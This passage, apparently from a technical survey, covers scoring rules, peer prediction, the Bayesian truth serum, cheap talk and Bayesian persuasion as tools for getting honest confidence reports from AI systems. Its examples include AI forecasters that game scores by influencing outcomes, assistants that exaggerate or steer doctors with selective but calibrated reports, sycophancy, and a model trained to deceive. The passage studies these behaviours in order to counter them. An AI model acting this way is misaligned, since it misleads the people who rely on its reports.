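|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Standard approval training | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| Adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 7.87 | 13.7 |

The adjusted reward made the model only slightly less helpful, but it also made the model's stated confidence only slightly more informative. Stated confidence did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so calibration error fell mainly because the model stated less confidence in everything. On grade-school mathematics without written reasoning, the model with the adjusted reward got only 10% of answers right and still had a calibration error of 0.80.

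The adjusted reward also isn't proper. It is linear in s, so the best report is always 0% or 100%, depending on whether the answer's expected score is above or below the average. And it trains the model to predict how the reward model will score the answer, which may differ from whether the answer is true.

Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward models' internal activity, subtracting the direction that distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones. This reduced the bias against hedging in all five models and left average accuracy on a general test at 70.1%. A similar edit for confidence labels raised one model's correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. At the same strength, it lowered another model's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model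 with the edited reward to see whether its stated confidence improved.

Even on questions they could answer correctly, the reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The same editing could not reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or doing other damage.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the example where agreeing scores one point more than correcting, the penalty is one point. They have not trained a model with this penalty. To use it, a developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs are false.

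Other remedies act on token probabilities. Huang and colleagues limited how far preference training could widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer. In Mistral-7B, this cut errors made with near certainty by up to 35% compared with standard preference training, with no loss on general reasoning tests. About 1,560 such errors remained, compared with 97 for the base model. Sahoo rescaled the answer probabilities after training, using 200 questions with known answers. The sycophantic model's calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.042, below the original model's 0.060 after the same correction.

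Reward models have often favoured long answers, and correcting this bias can raise a language model's stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the training that had left stated confidence unchanged. Answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence probably rose partly because hedges make answers longer. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind, and none had measured how confident the language model sounded after training with the corrected reward.

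## What if the answer is never checked, or the forecast changes the outcome?

A published forecast of a bank run can help cause one, because depositors who read it may withdraw their money. And no later event settles whether an essay is persuasive or a legal summary is fair. In both cases, proper scoring rules no longer guarantee that truthful reports score best.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

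Suppose that announcing a probability q for some event makes its actual probability 0.2 + 0.6q. If a forecaster knows this, its credence depends on what it plans to announce, so telling it to report its credence doesn't determine which number to report. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, therefore count a forecast as honest if it is still correct once announced. Here that requires q = 0.2 + 0.6q, so the only honest forecast is 50%.

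The Brier score gives the forecaster a reason to say something else. Putting p = 0.2 + 0.6q into the earlier formula for the expected loss gives

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p) \;=\; 0.2 + 0.2\,q(1-q)$$

The honest forecast of 50% has the worst expected score, with a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of either 0% or 100%. Announcing 100% overstates the event's probability by 20 points, but it also makes the event 80% likely, and an 80% event is easier to predict than a coin toss. Unlike before, the source can change p(1 − p).

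Some situations have several honest forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and because of how readers react, 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out correct. The newspaper would presumably prefer 10%. But under the formula Oesterheld and colleagues use for readers' reactions, the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is 100%, which raises the actual chance of a run to about 95%.

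The size of the distortion depends on the forecaster's influence and on the scoring rule. Write f(q) for the event's probability after the forecaster announces q, and let G be the curve from earlier that gives the expected score of a truthful report. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero shows that the best-scoring report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, satisfies

$$q - f(q) \;=\; f'(q)\,\frac{G'(q)}{G''(q)}$$

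The left side is the error in the announced forecast. On the right, f′ measures how strongly the announcement affects the event's probability, G′ how much the forecaster gains from making the event more likely, and G″ how sharply the rule penalises small misreports. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound of this form for any number of outcomes. They also prove that if the forecaster's influence varies smoothly and randomly from case to case, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one between 0 and 1, because that would require the right side to be exactly zero.

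For the Brier score, G′/G″ is q − ½, so the error is at most half of f′. Even weak influence can noticeably distort the forecast. If the event's probability is 0.56 + 0.2q, the honest forecast is 70%, but the best-scoring one is about 77%, which makes the actual probability 71%. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found that the Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

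With only two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing an exponential curve, G(q) = e^{Kq}, for which G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere. In the opening example, K = 60 makes the best report 52.5%, after which the event has a probability of 51.5%. But a given misreport then lowers the expected reward about 22,000 times as much when the true probability is near two thirds as when it is near one half, so a model trained on this reward would have little reason to be accurate around 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with this kind of accuracy, the penalty for a misreport varies exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

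Another approach is to give the forecaster no credit for influencing the outcome. Suppose it sets each new forecast to the probability that its last announcement produced. Starting from 90% in the opening example, it would announce 74%, then 64%, then 59%, and approach the honest 50%. In the bank example, the starting point determines which honest forecast the public gets, because the forecaster would settle at 10% if it started below 60% and at 90% if it started above.

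Whether an AI system is rewarded for influencing outcomes depends on how developers train it. Reinforcement learning would reward this influence if developers published each sampled forecast and then rewarded it based on the outcome. Training on past events does not. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that a model trained only on past events might still exploit its influence later if it recognises that its forecasts can now affect outcomes.

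### Scoring only the forecasts that no one acts on

Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals to have an AI forecaster predict only situations it can't influence. One way is to hide a random share of its forecasts, score only those, and let people act only on the others. As long as the forecaster can't tell which forecasts people will see, its best report is the probability of the event if nobody sees the forecast.

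That removes the reward for manipulation, but it also changes which probability the forecaster reports. In the opening example, if the event has a 40% chance when no one hears a forecast, the forecaster reports 40%, and announcing it raises the chance to 44%. When the forecast is a warning, the probability without it may be what the listener wants. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, for example, needs to know how likely kidney failure is without treatment. But someone then has to let some cases proceed without acting on the forecast, which a hospital could rarely justify.

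### Forecasts that guide a choice

The listener can also ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take, but the forecaster can still influence which action the listener takes. Suppose patients recover half the time on treatment A and a quarter of the time on treatment B, and a doctor chooses the treatment with the better forecast. The forecaster receives a logarithmic score only for the chosen treatment.

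If the forecaster reports both probabilities truthfully, the doctor chooses A and the forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5, about −0.69. If it instead reports a 20% chance for A, the doctor chooses B, and the truthful 25% for B has an expected score of about −0.56. The false report improves the forecaster's expected score because B's likely failure is easier to predict, but it sends the patient to the worse treatment. The forecaster has no stake in the treatment itself, unlike an adviser who wants the listener to take a particular action.

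Hudson takes this example, with unnamed actions in place of treatments, from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve the problem for a single forecaster if the listener always picks the best-looking action. The known ways around this result have drawbacks. The listener can choose at random, giving every action some chance, but must then sometimes take terrible actions. Or the listener can let the forecaster choose and reward it according to how well things turn out, but must then put a value on every outcome.

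Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's reward is its own proper score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. Making the outcome more predictable raises everyone's score equally, so it doesn't increase anyone's reward.

Suppose two forecasters advise the doctor, who believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one says 20% for A and the other truthfully says 50%, the doctor still chooses A, and the first forecaster loses about 0.22 on average. If both say 20%, the doctor chooses B and both get zero. But either one could then switch to 50%, which would make the doctor choose A, and gain about 0.22 on average from the other. Overstating B's chances fails too, because the doctor then chooses B and the inflated forecast scores worse than an accurate one.

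Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report), the listener picks the best action and the forecasts for that action are truthful. Forecasts for the other actions may be somewhat false. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with these properties must be zero-sum, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce them by accident. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, so they don't guarantee that honesty remains best when one forecaster knows more than another.

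Hudson tested small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, not language models or real events. When ordinary training gave the networks credit for influencing the choice of action, their accuracy across all the actions rose and then fell sharply, and the listener's results stopped improving. Under the zero-sum reward, both accuracy and the listener's results kept rising. The zero-sum reward also undid manipulation that a network had already learned. When the same network made two different competing forecasts, this reward worked faster than simply removing the incentive to manipulate.

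Asking for a separate forecast for each action works only if the list of actions is detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose for lunch but not which dish to order. The forecaster can predict a disappointing meal, and the professor may then order something cheap that makes the prediction come true.

### Scoring reports against other reports

When no outcome will settle a question, a grader can compare each source's report with those of other sources. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced this method, called peer prediction, in 2005. In their version, the grader converts each report into a forecast of another source's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

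Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and two sources each reach the right verdict 80% of the time, independently. A source that thinks the claim is true should expect the other to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The grader therefore treats a report of "true" as a 68% forecast that the other source will say "true", and a report of "false" as a 32% forecast. If the other source is truthful, the expected Brier loss is 0.22 for reporting "true" and 0.35 for reporting "false". The source can therefore expect a lower loss from reporting truthfully, even though the grader never learns whether the claim is true.

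But honest reporting is only one equilibrium. If both sources always say "true" without looking at the claim, each has a loss of 0.10, which is lower than the loss from honest reporting, and neither can reduce it by changing its own report. The method also requires the grader to know the 80% and the even chance in advance.

The economist Drazen Prelec removed the need for that knowledge in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

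$$\ln\frac{\text{share of respondents who gave it}}{\text{geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it}}$$

An answer scores well when it is more common than the respondents predicted. A second part of the score uses a logarithmic rule to reward accurate predictions.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) use the question "Have you ever exaggerated the deductions on your income tax return?" to explain why this favours the truth in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. People who have done so tend to think it more common than people who haven't. Suppose those whose true answer is yes predict that 60% will say yes, those whose true answer is no predict 30%, and everyone knows both predictions. The table shows the score each person would expect for either answer if their own prediction turned out exactly right.

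| True answer | Predicted share of "yes" | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | +0.28 | −0.22 |
| No | 30% | −0.21 | +0.17 |

Someone who has exaggerated expects 60% of people to say "yes" but expects the average prediction to be only about 45%, because people who haven't exaggerated guess too low. So that person expects "yes" to be surprisingly common, and everyone else expects "no" to be surprisingly common. If the grader rewarded the most popular answer instead, a person who expected to be in the minority would gain by lying.

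The proof assumes a large group of people who start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, and Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets those conditions. Truth-serum scoring still worked reasonably well on people. In one experiment, 133 people saw 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and said which they recognised. Those competing for a $25 prize based on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than the control group did, and about as many of the real ones. This held even when the experimenters also paid ten cents for every item a person claimed to recognise.

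The truth serum is also of limited use to a listener who wants the probability that an answer is right, because the percentages it rewards are predictions of what other respondents will say. A model could truthfully predict that 90% of its copies will answer "kidney disease" while giving that diagnosis a 60% chance of being right.

### When the sources make the same mistakes

The truth serum gives everyone a score of zero if they all give the same answer and predict that everyone will, because the ratio in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is zero. It still rewards other forms of coordination. On a yes-or-no question, a group whose members all report the opposite of what they believe, and adjust their predictions to match, scores exactly as well as a truthful group.

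People would have to arrange such a scheme, but copies of one language model don't have to, because they share their parameters and a change in training that shifts one copy's habits shifts them all. Copies also share their mistakes. When they all hold the same false belief, comparing their answers can't expose it, even if every copy reports truthfully. Hudson's proof assumes identical information, but peer prediction works only if the sources have some information of their own.

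Repeated answers from one model often repeat its errors. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three further answers all supported the original wrong one in four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Anthropic's Sonnet. Different models often make the same errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

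Errors shared by every model can be much rarer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of different models was unanimous and genuinely wrong on only four of 198 science questions. Each time, the models had made the same conventional assumption, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole.

### Training language models with peer prediction

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use a small language model as the grader. The grader estimates the probability of model A's answer before and after seeing model B's answer. Model B's reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, so B gets a higher reward when its answer helps the grader predict A's. If all the models have the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward.

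Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. The grader had only 135 million parameters, yet it did better in this role than a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly. One explanation they offer is that a weak grader can't solve the question itself, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and loses more reward.

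The scores depended on how many copies in the group were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter grader and four copies of one model, a lone deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored better once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller grader, honest copies still scored better when half the group was deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. The theorems cover only one source deviating alone, not collusion.

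Results also varied widely by subject. Average peer-prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy across topics in mathematics (0.80), but not in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so models tended to score higher on topics where they were less accurate. This is discouraging because the method is meant for questions without checkable answers, many of which are in the humanities. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the grader by testing candidates on a few questions with known answers, but a developer may not have such questions in the subjects where the method is most needed.

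### A truth serum against sycophancy

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, August 2026) used the Bayesian truth serum itself as a training reward. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, was given true-or-false questions together with a user's stated opinion. It answered each question 64 times, and each time it also predicted how many answers would be "true". The 64 responses served as the survey group, so the reward could be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

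The idea is that a response siding with the user carries no information of its own. Once the predictions account for how often the model sides with the user, such agreement is no longer surprisingly common. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, a response that follows the user then earns a lower average reward than one that reports the model's own view. They don't prove that training on this reward makes sycophancy rarer.

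The truth serum reduced sycophancy in SmolLM3-3B. When the user stated an opinion, the share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Training the same model on correct answers reduced sycophancy by a similar amount. On three of four other small models, the truth serum made no significant difference to sycophancy on these questions. The fourth, Phi-3, improved under one of two prompts, but later in training it collapsed into giving the same answer whatever the user said. The researchers had to use the correct answers to pick out an earlier version.

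It is also unclear why the reward works. When only the part that rewards surprisingly common answers was used, SmolLM3-3B collapsed in the same way as Phi-3, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. The part that rewards accurate predictions doesn't depend on which answer a response gives, yet using it alone reduced sycophancy by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, but they suggest that telling the model in the prompt that surprisingly common answers would earn rewards may have been enough to discourage it from agreeing with users.

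A developer who already has correct answers can use ordinary training instead. Training on examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the answer cut the rate of changed answers to 1%, with about one eightieth of the computation. The truth serum at best brings out what the model already believes, so if the model is wrong about kidney disease, the reward preserves the error.

### Scoring written reports

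Many useful answers are paragraphs, with no single verdict or number to score. A language model can grade them, but a student or model that knows this may score higher by padding an answer with invented remarks. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead applies proper scoring to text, using peer reviews of student homework.

A language model breaks the instructor's reviews into points that a review can agree or disagree with, such as "the base case of the proof is correct". It then reads the student's review and records "agree", "disagree" or nothing for each point. A proper scoring rule scores each entry against the instructor's view of that homework, and treats silence as a report of how often the point holds across the class. A student who has no idea therefore can't expect to gain by guessing. The reward stays proper even if the language model makes mistakes,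 as long as it reverses a student's meaning less than half the time.

Many proper rules would do this, so Lu and colleagues choose the one that best fits the marks instructors gave to the reviews. On 22 assignments from two algorithms courses, its scores correlated with those marks at 0.72, compared with 0.29 for an earlier proper rule that they had not fitted to the marks. The experiment shows that a proper rule's scores can resemble an instructor's marks, but because it used existing reviews, it didn't test whether the rule makes students or models more truthful.

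The method still needs a trusted review for comparison, though an instructor could write one for only some of the homework without telling students which. It also loses most of the information in a probability report. Lu and colleagues designed the rule for three responses because the students' reviews took one side, took the other, or said nothing. Under the theory, "the base case is likely correct" could count as a 70% report, but someone would first have to decide what number "likely" stands for.

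## How much can a biased source convey when talk costs nothing?

Often nobody scores a probability report. The doctor hears "80%" and acts on it. The source may still have a stake in what the doctor believes. Suppose the medical assistant belongs to a company that sells kidney tests and earns more when doctors think kidney disease is slightly more likely than it is. Economists call the assistant's messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send, bind no one and can't be verified.

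Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased source can convey to a listener who knows about its bias. In the standard example, the source has a credence p, which the listener considers equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The source sends a message, and the listener then forms a belief a. The listener's loss is (a − p)², which is smallest when a = p. The source's loss is (a − p − b)², where b is its bias, so its loss is smallest when a = p + b. If b = 0.12, an assistant that gives kidney disease a 50% chance does best when the doctor believes the chance is 62%.

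### Why the listener can't believe exact reports

If the doctor believes every number, the assistant with a credence of 50% gets its preferred outcome by saying "62%". If the doctor sees through this and subtracts 12 points, the assistant does best by saying "74%". *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game* (Minozzi and Woon, 2018) describes how, when the scale has a maximum, each correction makes a larger exaggeration worthwhile, until every message is at the maximum and the listener learns nothing from it.

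A source that wants the listener's belief somewhat inflated can't report its exact credence in equilibrium, whatever words it uses, because at 50% it would always gain by sending the message it would send at 62%. A message can be credible only if the next higher one would raise the listener's belief further than even this source wants. The source can therefore convey only which of several intervals its credence lies in.

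### How long the intervals are

Let the intervals have boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. A listener who learns only that the credence lies in interval j does best to adopt its midpoint, aⱼ. A source whose credence is exactly on the boundary tⱼ must be indifferent between the messages for the intervals on either side. Otherwise, sources just across the boundary would switch messages too. Since this source wants a belief of tⱼ + b, that value must be halfway between the two midpoints:

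$$t_j + b \;=\; \frac{a_j + a_{j+1}}{2} \;=\; \frac{t_{j-1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}}{4}$$

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1} - t_j \;=\; (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b$$

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

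At b = 0.12, this expression is 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so at most two intervals are possible. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. A doctor who hears the low message settles on 0.13, and one who hears the high message settles on 0.63. A source at 0.26 wants the doctor to believe 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the messages. A source at 0.20 wants 0.32 and prefers the low message, while a source at 0.30 wants 0.42 and prefers the high one.

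The table shows the largest possible number of intervals for several biases. The loss is the average squared distance between the listener's belief and the source's credence.

| Bias b | Intervals | Boundaries between them | Listener's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
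| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Even a small bias removes a lot of detail, mostly at the top of the scale. At b = 0.04, the lowest interval is one percentage point wide and the highest is 49 points wide. Low messages can be precise because they go against the source's interest. A doctor who hears the highest message can't tell a credence of 55% from one of 95%, even though the assistant wants to shift the doctor's belief by only four points.

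The source is also worse off because of this. Its average loss is the listener's loss plus b², which comes to 0.050 at b = 0.12. If the listener knew the source's credence, the source would lose only b², or 0.014. It would therefore gain from anything that made exact reports believable, such as a penalty for lying or a way to commit to a reporting rule in advance.

Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that these interval equilibria exist. They corrected the proof, and the theorem still holds.

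### Equilibria in which messages carry nothing

The table gives only the most informative equilibrium for each bias. At b = 0.04 there are also equilibria with three, two and one intervals. In the one-interval equilibrium, which economists call babbling, the source's messages have no connection to its credence, and the listener ignores them and keeps its estimate at 50%. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, because the listener would ignore an informative message and the messages the source does send contain no information. Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, including zero.

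Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they compare equilibria before the source learns its credence. Once the source knows its credence, it may prefer an equilibrium with fewer intervals. At b = 0.12, for example, a source with a credence of 30% wants the listener to believe 42%. It therefore prefers babbling, which leaves the listener at 50%, to the two-interval equilibrium, in which the listener would believe 63%.

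Simulations suggest that learning tends to move away from babbling. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple reinforcement learning programs, a source and a listener, play a version of the game with six possible states. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Play nearly always converged to an equilibrium or very close to one, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew. At intermediate biases, the programs reached the most or second most informative equilibrium.

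### People reveal more than the theory allows

Cai and Wang (2003) tested the theory on students in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. A sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the sender's number. The sender earned more the closer the receiver's choice was to the sender's number plus a known gap. The table compares correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those Cai and Wang observed.

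| Gap | Number and message, theory | Observed | Number and choice, theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as interests diverged, as the theory predicts. But they were more informative than in any equilibrium, except at the smallest gap, where the theory already predicts full honesty. Receivers did not get the full benefit of this extra information. At gaps of 1.2 and 2, their choices tracked the true number slightly less well than in equilibrium. At a gap of 4, they averaged 66 points, but would have averaged 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5.

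Cai and Wang explain this by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, while others name the number they want the receiver to choose. Some receivers believe what they hear, while others subtract the gap. A receiver who subtracts 4 from a truthful message ends up as far off as one who trusts a message inflated by 4. To correct a report, the listener therefore needs to know both the source's bias and how the source responds to it. In a session of 31 rounds with changing partners, Cai and Wang found no clear sign that people learned.

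Senders' excess honesty in these experiments doesn't seem to come from having to name a number, which makes it hard to give a vague answer like "somewhere above 26%". In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) let half of their senders type whatever they liked. The correlation between the true number and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers, so free text moved results further from the theory's prediction. Senders received most of the extra earnings from free text.

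The excess need not come from a taste for honesty, either. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, found that the vast majority of truthful messages in their strategic setting were also the sender's best response given the sender's beliefs.

### Language models state the truth plus the bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put language models in the source's position. Each prompt gave the model a true value between 0 and 1, the payoffs and the bias, and asked for one short message. A statistical program acted as the listener, learning which true values went with a model's messages. The researchers logged 39,569 calls to eight models. Four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reason before they answer.

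The researchers scored informativeness by how well a message identified which of 20 equal bands contained the true value, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full disclosure.

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required message format in 16.4% of calls, above the 10% limit the researchers set in advance.

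The models mostly stated the true value plus the bias, rather than dividing the scale into intervals. If the true value was 0.50 and the bias was 0.12, a model would say "0.62". When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they stated were within 0.002 of that sum. These messages were highly informative but not truthful. They were almost equally informative whether the prompt told the model to maximise its payoff or said that accurate and honest communication was important.

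To test whether the models could play the equilibrium, the researchers told them how many intervals it had, but not the boundaries. The four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, and the other four almost never did. At b = 0.01, the reasoning models' informativeness fell to between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the theoretical 0.53. These models may have worked out the boundaries or remembered a textbook formula. When the researchers instead gave a number of intervals impossible at that bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages, while the other models did so at most 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 often complied by sending labels such as "Interval 9".

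An error in the analysis at first hid the reasoning models' success. The program playing the listener took the first number in each message as an estimate, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the program found only two intervals and an informativeness of 0.17. After the researchers changed the program to distinguish the formats, it found six intervals and an informativeness of 0.54. The count of correct intervals comes from a direct check of the messages' wording, which didn't use a fitted program.

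The hint made the models worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The listening program learned each model's constant exaggeration and removed it, so a model that stated the value plus the bias lost only about b². Following the equilibrium would have added the loss from vagueness. So the experiment can't show whether models would become vague if that improved their payoffs, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also gave the models the value to report on. A model that reports its confidence in a diagnosis must first form an estimate, and it may not have been told what its developer stands to gain.

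Other cheap-talk experiments on language models concern promises rather than probabilities. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small models play repeated games in pairs, with or without a non-binding message before each round. Messages cut the rate at which models switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, and average payoffs rose. Such messages can therefore change what models do, but these models had no private information to exaggerate.

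### When the listener can subtract the exaggeration

As in the earlier example of a bonus for sounding sure, a doctor who knows that the assistant always adds 12 points can subtract them and lose no information, except near the top of the scale. The correction works only if the doctor has the right number. Subtracting 12 points when the assistant adds only four leaves the doctor's belief eight points too low. In that example, the Brier penalty also limited the exaggeration to a fixed amount. Cheap talk has no such penalty, so a source that adapts has a reason to exaggerate more.

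Suppose the doctor has learned to subtract 12 points, and the assistant's credence is 60%. The assistant usually says "72%" in this case, and the doctor believes 60%. If it once says "84%" instead, the doctor believes 72%, which is what the assistant wants. The models in the benchmark could not learn that a larger exaggeration works, because they received no feedback and each call was separate. Reinforcement learning on doctors' reactions could teach them this. It would reward an occasional larger exaggeration while doctors still applied the old correction, which would make such exaggerations more common.

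In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a source that learns in this way. The source was a simple reinforcement learning program, and the listener always knew how it was currently choosing its messages. They proved that, unless the bias is very small, the program never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it kept using the same message for all the highest states. Below those, each state took over the message of a state above it, so the meanings of the messages kept shifting. Because the listener always knew the current meanings, the messages conveyed more information than in the best equilibrium, and both sides were better off.

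Condorelli and Furlan's programs did settle into stable behavior. Two differences are that their listener also had to learn and that both programs gradually stopped experimenting. How much an adapting source conveys therefore seems to depend on how the listener learns as well as on the source's bias.

Listeners' corrections for exaggeration can lag behind changes in the source. In an experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two senders with private preferences advised one receiver. The senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that something similar could happen with a learning program if the listener adapts more slowly than the program does. The program would overshoot in trying to influence a listener whose behaviour had already changed, and its messages might end up conveying no information. Doctors could be in that position if a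 company retrained its assistant every few weeks, because they would still be correcting for the exaggeration they had learned to expect from an earlier version.

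## Can a source be well calibrated and still steer its listener?

If an assistant exaggerated, a doctor who compared its reports with what happened to the patients would eventually notice. But a source can also steer its listener with reports that match the observed frequencies exactly.

Suppose 30 of every 100 patients have kidney disease, and a doctor treats anyone whose probability of disease is at least 50%. The company that makes the doctor's AI assistant earns a fee for each treatment. If the assistant could tell who is sick and reported it, the doctor would treat 30 patients. If it instead reports 50% for all 30 sick patients and 30 of the healthy ones, and 0% for the other 40, the doctor treats 60. The assistant's calibration error is still zero, because half of the first group is sick and nobody in the second is.

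*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, but still convicts 60% of defendants.

Calibration limits how far a source can steer its listener. The average of a calibrated source's reports equals the overall rate of disease, here 30%. Patients reported at 50% or more can make up at most 60% of the total, because 0.6 × 0.5 already gives 0.3. For an overall rate r and a higher threshold t, the largest possible share of patients reported at t or above is r/t. A doctor who treated only at 90% or above would treat at most a third of the patients.

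The company gets all the benefit of this arrangement, and the doctor gets none. Without the assistant, the doctor would treat nobody and be wrong about the 30 sick patients, whereas with it the doctor is wrong about 30 healthy ones. A threshold of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad.

Whether a source gains from being vague depends on how its payoff varies with the listener's belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the source when the payoff is a convex function of that belief, and no disclosure is best when it is concave. The company's fee is neither, because it jumps from zero to the full amount at 50%. The company therefore does best by mixing in just enough healthy patients to keep the report at 50%.

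### Withholding detail is not the same as lying

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses an investigation before knowing how it will turn out, and then has to report the result in full. The prosecutor therefore always reports truthfully, unlike an assistant that knows a patient is healthy and says "50%".

The company could do the same by giving the assistant access to only one blood test, which comes back positive for every sick patient and for three in seven healthy ones. After a positive result, the assistant's credence really is 50%. All its reports are then truthful and calibrated, but the company has still steered the doctor into treating 60 patients through its choice of test.

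The table compares four ways of reporting on the 100 patients.

| Reports | Calibration error | Average Brier score | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "100%" or "0%", always correct | 0 | 0 | 30 |
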